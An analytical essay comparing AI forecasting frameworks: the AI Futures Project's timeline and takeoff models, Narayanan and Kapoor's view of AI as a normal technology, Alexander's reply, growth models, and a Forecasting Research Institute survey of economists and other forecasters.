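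According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings. That is close to their own forecast for its arrival. They add that neither GATE's builders nor Tom Davidson claims to have a model that works well for the period after AI research is fully automated, which is the period the AI Futures Project cares about most.

### The disputed shape becomes a setting

The AI Futures Model, which the group released on December 31, 2025, covers both arrival and takeoff. Its first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire programming staff. This is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder. The second ends when AI matches the best human researcher's "research taste", or skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The third ends with superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that, in virtually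 all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

The first stage still extrapolates METR's time horizons, but against effective compute rather than calendar time. If companies buy chips more slowly, the horizon grows more slowly too. Users choose whether the trend is exponential, superexponential or subexponential, where each doubling is harder than the last. Because one model includes all these rival curves, anyone can see how much the choice between them changes the forecast.

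Kokotajlo's settings gave an Automated Coder in 2029 with his preferred superexponential trend. With an exponential trend and everything else unchanged, the forecast was 2034, five years later. If he also assumed that the faster doubling time of about four months would continue, the exponential forecast was 2030.

He was reluctant, though, to treat the curve's shape as an independent setting. Choosing an exponential trend changed what he thought a long horizon meant, and therefore the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. People can use the setting to compare the two curves, but someone who changes their mind about the curve may also have to change other values.

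Kokotajlo also doubted that the acceleration in METR's data since 2024 showed superexponential growth. Progress on other tests had sped up too, including tests where nobody expected superexponential growth. He thought a simpler explanation was that companies had begun to use far more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They could not keep increasing it at the same rate once it took up most of their training budget.

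The new model moved the group's arrival dates later by three to five years. With Lifland's median values, the old model with superexponential growth predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicts December 2031. Kokotajlo and colleagues break down this five-year delay as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay to the superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| New values, mostly for the time horizon trend | about 1 year |
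| AI speeds up research less before it can replace programmers | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | about 1 year |

The first and third rows are changes in parameter values, while the fourth and most of the second are changes in structure. The old model had no diminishing returns to software research, so if AI doubled the speed of research, progress stayed twice as fast forever. The authors had not noticed this assumption. The old model also used a more optimistic rule for how much AI helps before full automation, and had a bug in the same calculation. Structural corrections therefore account for up to three of the five years, and the authors write that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

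The largest correction was to AI's effect on research, the part of the model that titotal had tested by running it backward. The superexponential curve attracted more criticism, but the authors still prefer it.

### Two forecasters with one model

Kokotajlo and Lifland built the model together and agree about nearly all of its structure, but they disagree about the date. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave several reasons, including METR's improved set of tasks, strong results from new models and the rapid spread of coding agents. One of the new models, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed Kokotajlo enough for him to lower his estimate of the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

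When a reader asked what explained the remaining gap, Lifland replied in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog. He put his own two values into Kokotajlo's version of the model, one after the other.

| Setting | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Kokotajlo's forecast after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present doubling time of the horizon | 4 months | 4.5 months | Automated Coder moves from June to October 2028 |
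| 80 percent horizon that an Automated Coder needs | 1 year | 125 years | Automated Coder moves from October 2028 to December 2029 |

Lifland's own settings give November 2029, so these two values explain almost all of the difference between their versions of the model. Both also adjust the result by judgment, and Lifland adjusts his to a later date.

The 125-fold difference in the second row is partly a disagreement over what to measure rather than over a value. One reason Lifland gives for it is that he and Kokotajlo count the time for group projects differently. If 125 programmers work together for a year, the project takes one calendar year but 125 years of labour, and either is a defensible measure of how long it takes people. Lifland also thinks Kokotajlo accepts a less reliable Automated Coder.

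A factor of 125 is about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. In the model, this factor moves the date by only 14 months, because doublings get faster as AI speeds up research and the horizon grows superexponentially. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates are fairly close partly because the two forecasters agree about the shape of the horizon's growth.

### A measure that depends less on the shape

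By August 2026 the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift instead of horizon length. Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the horizon trend is.

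A simple version of the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers are now twice as fast, that the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, the wait would be 18 months. Because so few doublings are left, the disputed shape changes this forecast by only three months, compared with 17 months for the one-hour start in the earlier table.

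The disagreement is now about today's uplift. The fourfold speedup that Anthropic's engineers report would shorten the wait to 13 months, while Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of a 4 percent speedup, from a METR study, would lengthen it to 44 months. A well-run trial could narrow this wide range, but no trial can show whether a time horizon will go to infinity.

The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same arrival date for the Automated Coder, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same person chose the values for each method. The group acknowledges that its members may have leaned unconsciously towards results they already believed, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's output before he set his values. All three methods also feed the same larger model,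 where they determine only how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, so if the rest of that model has the wrong structure, all three forecasts will be wrong.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have not converged. When a reader pointed this out under the August update, Lifland replied that it was "somewhat concerning", since the absolute difference had stayed about the same. Between the December and April forecasts, the gap between their medians for the Automated Coder shrank slightly, to about two years. But both dates were much closer to the present by April, so the ratio of Lifland's expected wait to Kokotajlo's rose from about 1.6 to 1.9. The AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines update by early October 2026.

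### From automated coding to superintelligence

The dates so far concern arrival, whereas the AI Futures Model's takeoff forecast covers the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence. This forecast depends little on time horizons and most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Kokotajlo set this rate at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. According to Lifland's comment, using 2.1 instead of 3.0 lengthens Kokotajlo's takeoff from 1 year to 1.75. In August, Lifland raised his value to 2.3 after seeing unpublished results from a test of research taste, which brought it closer to Kokotajlo's.

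The structure of the takeoff forecast has also changed. The AI 2027 version used r, the return to research effort, and assumed that the leading company's computing power stayed fixed. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so takeoff was explosive. The new model derives this ratio from research taste. With Lifland's median values from December, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if only taste improved, and progress would slow. The doublings still get faster in 38 percent of his simulations, and in 17 percent the speedup is at least as steep as in the old model. The median takeoff is now longer, but very slow takeoffs are less likely because the company's computing power now grows.

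Modelers also disagree about whether to represent research taste separately. Davidson and Houlden express every improvement in AI researchers as an increase in their number. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this an unnatural unit because they expect an explosion to come mainly from AI that chooses better experiments. They estimate how fast research taste will improve from how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other skills. The estimate is indirect, since it depends on research taste improving as those skills did.

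The forecasters also adjust for what the model leaves out. In December, Lifland's simulations gave a 43 percent chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years, but he raised it to 60 percent, chiefly because AI might automate chip production and the wider economy. GATE represents these processes. The adjustment moves his median from above three years to below three years without changing the model's settings.

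Brendan Halstead, their co-author, made similar corrections to his takeoff forecast in August. He capped some simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years to allow for automated chip research, and gave a quarter of them a minimum of six months in case of delays nobody has thought of. The group had recently found one such delay. In its model, companies could benefit from new algorithms without first training a new AI system with them, and adding the training runs made takeoff somewhat slower.

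In the model's simulations, an early Automated Coder tends to coincide with a fast takeoff, since some of the same conditions produce both. Kokotajlo questions the direction of this relationship. He suspects that a late arrival could bring an extremely fast takeoff, because the world would have accumulated many more chips by then. In December 2025 he wrote that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more, for the time being, than evidence about parameter values, and that he expected little decisive evidence within a year.

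The August update also specified that all the forecast dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it down. Before then, the authors had never been clear whether they were predicting what will happen or what could happen if only technology set the pace. Someone who expects laws and institutions to hold AI back could accept all these dates and still forecast a much slower takeoff.

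## The view that AI is a normal technology, and why it rejects the framework

*AI 2027* and many of its critics disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow, but both assume that this growth largely determines how fast the world changes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) rejected that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*, published two weeks after *AI 2027*. They argued that AI's economic and social effects will take decades because people and institutions need that long to adopt a technology of this kind.

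Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. They use the phrase to describe today's AI, to predict its future and to recommend how to treat it. They consider their prediction the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in their newsletter of the same name. The guide reduces the thesis to the causal claim that a long chain of events separates a rise in AI's abilities from an effect on society, and that benefits and harms appear when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it. They write that anyone who accepts this account holds the normal technology view, whatever that person's specific predictions about AI, so they are defending a framework more than a forecast.

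### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

The chain has four stages. The first two cover the development of a technology, including turning it into products. The last two cover its diffusion, in which people learn to use those products, and organisations, laws and norms adapt to them. Narayanan gives each stage an example and its own measure of progress in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference.

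| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | large language models | benchmarks | researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | an AI code editor | studies of how much the product helps | reliability, and the last details of making a product work |
| Early adoption | individuals who make simple apps with AI | surveys | learning curves and safety |
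| Adaptation | software made separately for each client | economic indicators | organisations, laws and norms |

Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a blog analysis whose draft Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed, quotes their example of the American bar exam. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates, but the exam mostly tests recalling and applying legal knowledge, which language models do well. Lawyers spend their days on other work that is much harder to test.

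The last stage takes longest. In an interview with the publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan imagined an AI that could write a company's entire business software from a prompt. Today a software firm builds one product, and thousands of clients adjust their work to it. With such an AI, it would make more sense for developers to sit down with each client and generate software that fits how that client works. Narayanan expects this change to take decades and thinks its pace depends little on how fast AI improves.

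The evidence on early adoption comes from how intensively people use AI. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that an hour with AI was about 25 percent more productive than an hour without it. These figures are now two years old, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on use rising only as fast as people change their habits, not on it staying this low.

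Another of their examples supports the argument less well than they suggest. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 percent of its paying users chose them on a given day. Narayanan blamed slow changes in users' habits. But the AI as Normal Technology guide also reports that use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to select them automatically. Much of the delay therefore came from a fault in the product, which one release fixed. A new release can remove some obstacles to adoption but not others, such as a law or a hospital's division of labour. A forecaster needs to know the proportion of each kind, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate.

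### Limits that better design doesn't remove

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the early stages depend on what people learn in the later ones, so slow adoption also slows the growth of AI's abilities. They therefore also deny that very fast progress in methods would produce very capable AI in laboratories before it was widely used, as it would if the four stages simply followed one another.

The main comparison in "AI as Normal Technology" is between chess and driving. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, became better at chess than any person within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve in a loop, since better software allows more driving, which produces better data. But this process took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how much each version could drive.

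A made-up example shows why faster engineering wouldn't have helped much. Suppose a company wants to expand its fleet from 10 cars to about 10,000. Each round of trials takes two years on the road, and regulators then let the company quadruple its fleet. Engineers need another year after each round to improve the software. The company needs five rounds, or 15 years. If an AI could do all the engineering overnight, the trials alone would still take 10 years.

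Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever errors have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the work well. New medical or economic knowledge may require experiments on people and organisations, and they think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers expand such experiments quickly. Firms keep some useful knowledge secret, and their staff know much of the rest but haven't written it down. Other obstacles are political. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

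All these limits lie outside the AI system, which is why the essay gives so little space to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. AI that rewrites its own code doesn't shorten a drug trial or pass a law. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't overcome the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. They also say that researchers were nowhere near achieving recursive self-improvement. That claim looks weaker now that Anthropic counts 26 percent of its AI research as led by Claude, but the argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on it.

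Narayanan and Kapoor qualify this in a footnote to the same guide, where they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. News of self-improvement should therefore lower anyone's confidence in the normal technology view at least a little. They can consistently say that self-improvement isn't the main question for them, but not that it is irrelevant.

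The same reasoning shapes their idea of AGI. In late 2025 they and three AI 2027 authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, generalise, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Such systems, which the statement compares to "humans in the cloud", could do virtually everything people do, only faster and more cheaply.

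AI 2027 treats strong AGI as something a company could build. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a joint property of a system and its environment, and don't expect work inside a laboratory, such as making language models larger, to produce it. On their account, the same system might match the best employees at a firm that records all its procedures, but fall well short at a firm where people keep the procedures only in their heads. It would have to learn the second firm's work by doing it, and the firm would decide how much to let it do. If so, no test inside the laboratory could establish that a system is strong AGI.

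### Why they don't want a middle position

The two camps have become so well known that many people have looked for a view halfway between them. Narayanan and Kapoor advise against this in the AI as Normal Technology guide. They think AI 2027 and their own essay each present a coherent worldview, with different accounts of how technology changes society, so someone who combines pieces of both may contradict themselves.

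Combining dates from the two sides can produce a forecast that neither side's reasons support. For example, a reader might take a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 from one side and decades of slow adoption from the other, and conclude that the world will have superintelligence for thirty years before much happens. But AI 2027 predicts that superintelligence will help remove the obstacles to its own adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of adoption partly because they doubt that anyone will build such a system.

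They conclude from this that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. They expect any serious error to be in the structure of their model (f) rather than in its parameters (θ). If AI research becomes automated and the resulting systems get around every institution in their way, the forecast will be wrong even if it correctly estimated the length of a drug trial.

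Still, people can accept part of this view without accepting all of it. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that readers can coherently accept their argument about the economy and reject their argument about safety, because the two hardly overlap. The economists Moll and Imas accept an explosion in AI's capabilities, a claim typical of one camp, but not in growth, which puts their forecast closer to the other camp's. Their position is consistent, and Narayanan and Kapoor could even count it as a version of their own, since they say their argument about slow effects holds however fast AI methods improve.

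Proponents of the normal-technology view also decline to describe the years that interest their opponents most. When the AI 2027 team asks what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look much like 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they reply that such scenarios make sense only within the other worldview. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but not about computers. This is a reasonable limit on what they claim to know, but it makes their view harder to score, because a forecast of "decades" without a date or a probability can be consistent with many surprising events.

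### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, answered the essay in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He calls the disagreement paradigmatic. His side expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and then to be capable enough to invalidate any calculation about what AI can't do. He considers this the key disagreement and is surprised that the essay treats it as something of a side issue.

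Alexander doesn't think the loop has to wait for hospitals. He names three groups whose adoption matters most: the AI companies themselves, governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and already apply their newest models to their own research. A slow diffusion of AI into the rest of the economy would therefore not delay the explosion in ability, and a superintelligent system could afterwards help with the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. (Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.)

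He also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor study the wrong adopters. They found that courts and hospitals mostly still use simple statistical tools for decisions about individuals, decades after better methods became available. He believes the boldest users determine the pace of adoption, often by bypassing their institutions. He cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year before. Both figures can be right because the questions differ, but these forecasters disagree about how AI is used now almost as much as they disagree about its future.

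Alexander questions the speed limits by pointing out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so nothing about driving itself requires twenty years of data. Today's AI needs that much because it learns little from each example. He sees no reason why AI should stay that inefficient, or stop improving when it reaches the human level, so he treats data efficiency as a parameter in the models.

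In the example of the 10 cars, this would reduce the number of rounds. An AI that learned a thousand times as much from each mile would learn in one round what the slower system learns in the whole programme, so the company could finish in about two years instead of ten. Alexander has found a gap in the argument from driving, because part of what looked like an external limit was a weakness of the software.

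But learning to drive well and showing that one drives well take different amounts of data. If human drivers cause one fatal crash in every 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without one before we can say with 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe, however efficiently it learned to drive. Regulators could accept other evidence, such as simulations. They already license teenagers after a short test, because they have long experience with teenage drivers. Whether they would accept such limited road evidence for AI depends on institutions, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

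Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automation would probably enter AI research gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. Their opponent Alexander agrees, because the curves in his side's models are also smooth, though very steep.

Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to answer point by point. In the AI as Normal Technology guide, they say that Alexander mostly talks past them and that his cruxes are quite different from the ones they recognise. Their example is his discussion of human limits. He argues that there is no reason evolution on the savannah would have brought people close to the best possible performance at, say, forecasting. They had argued that human ability isn't a biological quantity, because tools, training and accumulated knowledge let people today do far more than their ancestors with nearly the same brains. In their view, better AI would be another such tool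 and would raise human ability too.

A comment on AI as Normal Technology, evidently by Narayanan, describes the misunderstanding as completely symmetric. He recalls discussing AI-run companies with Ajeya Cotra and feeling that what he was saying was close to a tautology. He could tell that she had different background assumptions but struggled to work out what they were.

Alexander's point about AI companies most needs an answer, because it doesn't require anyone outside them to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that these companies can't build very powerful AI without feedback from the world. So the two sides share the question of whether AI research is more like chess or more like driving, even if neither lists it among its cruxes. Researchers can test many ideas about software on their own chips and get results within hours or weeks, but they can't find out in the same way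 whether an AI will handle a client's emergency or a badly run factory. Alexander's loop can run inside one company if skills learned on the first kind of problem carry over to the second. Otherwise, the loop may produce AI that is superb at AI research but still has to learn most other work slowly.

### An attempt to rebuild the view from parameters

A modeller might still suspect that the view of AI as a normal technology amounts to a set of pessimistic parameter values. Task-automation models already include the return to research effort, r, and the elasticity of substitution. With r at 0.8, an elasticity of 0.5 and long delays before firms adopt AI, such a model should forecast the world that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

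It does produce slow growth. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks in the economy by 2030, at no cost, and that with r below 1 it then improves too slowly to raise that share. Each year, organisations hand over 1 percent of the tasks that AI can do but people still perform. After ten years AI does 4.8 percent of all tasks. If people put the time they save into the remaining tasks, an elasticity of 0.5 gives output of 1/0.952², or 1.10 times its old level. This adds about 1 percentage point to growth each year, which is between Aghion and Bunel's estimates from computers and from electricity. After thirty years AI does 13 percent of all tasks, and the extra growth is still a little under 1 point a year.

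A fixed delay in adoption changes the date of takeoff but not its speed. If every organisation adopts each AI system 30 years after it becomes available, a three-year takeoff in the laboratory becomes a three-year takeoff in the economy 30 years later. Narayanan and Kapoor instead predict gradual change throughout, so to represent their view the model needs a limit on how much organisations can change in a year.

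The handover rule above supplies such a limit, but it also makes the forecast depend on AI's abilities in a way that doesn't fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Suppose a new model appears in 2030 that can do 90 percent of all tasks instead of half. Organisations then have more tasks waiting, so the 1 percent they hand over is a larger number, and the extra growth over the next decade rises from 1 point a year to 1.8. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, just as disappointment with GPT-5 shouldn't have won them supporters. They expect slow effects even if abilities continue to advance rapidly.

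Their position fits better with a different rule, under which organisations can reorganise only a fixed amount of work each year, however much AI could do.

| What organisations hand over each year | Extra growth if AI can do half of all tasks | Extra growth if AI can do 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the tasks that are waiting | 1.0 points a year | 1.8 points a year |
| 0.5 percent of all tasks | 1.0 points a year | 1.0 points a year |

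With the second rule, r has no effect on the decade's growth, whether it is 0.8 or 3, because AI can already do far more than organisations have adapted to use. The first attempt therefore gave Narayanan and Kapoor an opinion about r that their argument doesn't need. Alexander himself quotes their statement that the argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Proof that r is 3 would refute the pessimistic version of the task-automation model, but not their model.

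One more parameter is enough to combine the two rules. If the number of tasks handed over each year is proportional to the number waiting, raised to some power, then with suitable constants a power of 1 gives the first rule and a power of 0 gives the second. This part of the dispute can therefore be stated formally as a disagreement over the value of that power, which is useful because it concerns whether organisations reorganise faster when AI can do more. The evidence would have to come from firms, hospitals and ministries, but nearly all the effort described above has gone into measuring what happens inside AI companies.

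Other parts of the view are harder to add to the models. Every model in the preceding sections has some quantity for AI's ability, whether effective compute, a time horizon or a level on Korinek and Suh's ladder of tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that intelligence is a single quantity, and say that what matters for AI's effects is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. In his slides, Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess, where people are limited by computation and a computer can far surpass them. He says the limits in writing are intrinsic to the task, while those in medical research come from missing knowledge, which somebody has to get from the world.

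Alexander replies that people often compare intelligence successfully when the difference is large. It may be meaningless to ask whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. This answers the claim that nobody can rank minds at all, but it doesn't establish the stronger assumption the models depend on, that one ranking predicts how much better a mind will do at every task. If only 20 percent of tasks are like chess and the elasticity is 0.5, AI that does those tasks instantly and for free raises output to at most 1/0.8², or about 1.6, times its old level. Further gains have to come from the other tasks, which more computing power may not improve.

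Even the division of work into tasks is doubtful. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Official projections show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified something radiologists do better than AI, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. One profession is weak evidence, and slow adoption alone might explain its projected growth. But if he is right, a model can have the correct share of automated tasks and still predict employment and output incorrectly.

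Production functions also assume that doing more work produces more value. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that competition may break this assumption in legal services and scientific research. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file ten times as many documents, the lawyers have produced more, but the court has still settled only one dispute. If a modeller counted only settled disputes as output, AI's contribution to the industry would be close to zero even though lawyers use it constantly. No value of the elasticity of substitution between AI and people would represent the competition that causes this.

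Finally, the essay recommends a future as well as predicting one. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep control of AI systems, and expect more and more human work to consist of specifying tasks and supervising the systems that do them. Second Thoughts reduces the view to one prediction, that there is no fast path to AI general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and one choice, that people won't give up supervision for speed. A forecasting model can include a parameter for how much supervision people choose, but it can't represent Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that their readers should help decide that amount.

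The three working tests proposed earlier give mixed results. Suitable parameter values can reproduce the slow growth, so the forecast alone doesn't prove that the disagreement is structural. The disagreement is structural on the other two tests, because the two sides mean different things by "ability" and the same benchmark result leads one side to change its dates but not the other. Narayanan and Kapoor still treat AI progress as relevant to their view. They are developing a system to detect when AI agents reach abilities that would make large effects possible in particular fields, and they say that reaching those abilities would put much more strain on their claims about the remaining barriers.

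### The part that comes down to one probability

The dispute may be less deep than this suggests. According to Asterisk, both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, except perhaps during a transition shortly before. They also agree that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, the world won't be normal, and the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

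These two agreements leave little room for disagreement about the decade as a whole. The probability of a radical transformation is

P(transformation) = P(AGI) × P(transformation if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(transformation if no AGI)

Suppose both sides put the chance of transformation at 95 percent with strong AGI and 5 percent without it. A forecaster who gives strong AGI a 60 percent chance within the decade gets a 59 percent chance of transformation, while one who gives it a 5 percent chance gets 9.5 percent. Their forecasts differ only because they disagree about P(AGI).

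The real positions roughly fit this pattern. When the statement appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035, so all three thought it more likely than not within about ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probability, but they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The two groups looked for strong disagreements about the near term but found none, because they agreed on so much of it.

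P(AGI) also summarizes the dispute better than the weight w discussed earlier, which only measured how much someone trusted each of two models. P(AGI) is the probability of an event, and within ten years people will have seen whether AI systems do virtually everything that top humans do.

Yet the two sides would make little progress by arguing about P(AGI), because their reasons for their estimates come from their frameworks. Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate when AI will automate AI research and what will follow. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how long it takes AI to learn from use in the world. If AI took over all programming at a leading company next year, the first group would raise P(AGI) sharply and the second might barely change it. The two sides would still disagree about how evidence bears on the outcome, because they disagree about how it bears on P(AGI).

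Narayanan and Kapoor also interpret the shared definition of strong AGI differently from AI 2027. They count a system as strong AGI only in an environment where it can do the work, so they see its arrival and deployment as largely one process. This helps explain why they readily accept that strong AGI within a decade would refute them, since it could exist in their sense only if the stages they expect to be slow had already happened quickly. AI 2027 allows for strong AGI running in a data centre before most of the world has noticed. Two people could therefore watch the same events and disagree about whether strong AGI had arrived, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that people won't necessarily know whether someone has built AGI even after the fact.

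The probability also concerns only when strong AGI arrives, so agreeing on it would not settle how fast takeoff would be. If both sides became certain that strong AGI would arrive in 2060, Alexander's side would still expect a rapid climb to superintelligence soon afterwards. The climb might even be faster, since Kokotajlo suspects that a later start would leave more chips available. Narayanan and Kapoor think their framework could remain useful if AI gets there gradually, though they consider the endpoint too distant to foresee. They reject fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. The probability therefore accounts for most of the disagreement about the next ten years but much less of the disagreement about takeoff.

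### Growth records, and the limits of language models

Some economists reach a similar forecast with less theory. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, thought powerful AI was likely by 2030 but expected growth close to its historical trend. One argument for such a forecast is that annual growth in rich countries stayed within a few percentage points even as electricity, cars, computers and the internet each changed daily life. Past growth rates already include the effects of these technologies, so another one of the same importance might only keep growth at its current rate.

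A forecast that extends the past growth rate does not take AI's ability as an input, so a benchmark result can change it only after the result shows up in output. The normal technology view is similar in this respect, but it also explains why change is slow. Without such an explanation, the forecast cannot indicate which observation would mean that the old rate is about to end. The forecast also depends on the period chosen. Growth looks steady over the past century, but over the past ten thousand years it accelerated enormously with farming and again with industry. The MTAIR model uses that longer record as a reason to expect another acceleration.

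In *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) draw on social theory to criticise writers who treat AGI less as a technology than as a kind of alchemy that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they reject the assumption that institutions are merely obstacles.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects a different part of the framework. He denies that large language models lead to human-level intelligence. A forecaster could represent this objection in Davidson's model by making the computing power needed to train AGI infinite for language models. But that requirement could never be met, so measuring how fast effective compute grows would no longer help predict when AGI will arrive. The date would depend on when somebody finds another kind of system that works, which forecasters can't predict from a trend in the performance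 of language models.

LeCun's denial concerns one route to human-level AI and doesn't imply anything about what happens after another route succeeds. Someone could accept it and still expect a takeoff within months of the right discovery, with the chips that companies had bought for language models ready to use. His claim is also easier to refute with a new result than Narayanan and Kapoor's position. He would be wrong if a language model learned new jobs as well as a capable person does, but their position would still depend on how many employers had changed the way they work.

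## Measuring which kind of disagreement is larger

Kokotajlo and Lifland traced most of their disagreement to two numbers. Alexander and Narayanan would not agree on a forecast just by exchanging numbers. Both kinds of disagreement exist, but finding out which accounts for more of the spread in forecasts requires comparing many forecasts at once.

In 2025 Tom Cunningham wrote about a related question, in a passage the Forecasting Research Institute later quoted: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI's abilities will grow, and much less about how fast people will adopt AI or how easily its work can replace human work.

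Cunningham's collection of growth forecasts gives this view some support, because forecasters who assume more automation generally expect more growth. Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model assume AI affects a tenth of the economy or less, and both get less than 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. Korinek and Suh get their 18 percent growth only after machines can do everything.

Forecasts can differ even when they assume the same amount of automation. In Aghion and Bunel's estimate, firms profitably use AI in 30 percent of tasks, and annual growth rises by 0.68 percentage points. In Epoch AI's GATE model, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, according to a passage that Cunningham quotes. Part of this gap arises because Aghion and Bunel assume that AI saves 40 percent of labour costs in the tasks where it is used, while GATE's AI does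 the whole task. Yet if AI eliminated all the labour costs in those tasks, Aghion and Bunel's formula would still add only 1.7 percentage points to annual growth. Most of the remaining difference comes from the structure of GATE, where higher output pays for more AI.

Published forecasts can't show which kind of disagreement is larger, because modellers who assume more automation also tend to use models in which automation has larger effects, and it is hard to tell how much each choice contributes. The obvious remedy is to ask the same people about both parameter values and model structure.

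### A survey of capability and effects

The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its survey of late 2025 and early 2026. A team led by Ezra Karger and Otto Kuusela questioned the 69 economists, along with 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

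The team described three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people do it today. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. The scenarios don't specify how widely people use these systems.

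Everyone gave a probability for each scenario, an overall growth forecast, and a forecast on the assumption that each scenario came true.

| Scenario | Economists' average probability | Their median forecast for American growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | 47% | 2.6% a year |
| Rapid | 14% | 3.3% a year |

For the overall and rapid forecasts, people also gave a low figure that they thought growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a 10 percent chance of exceeding. The team fitted a probability distribution to each person's three figures.

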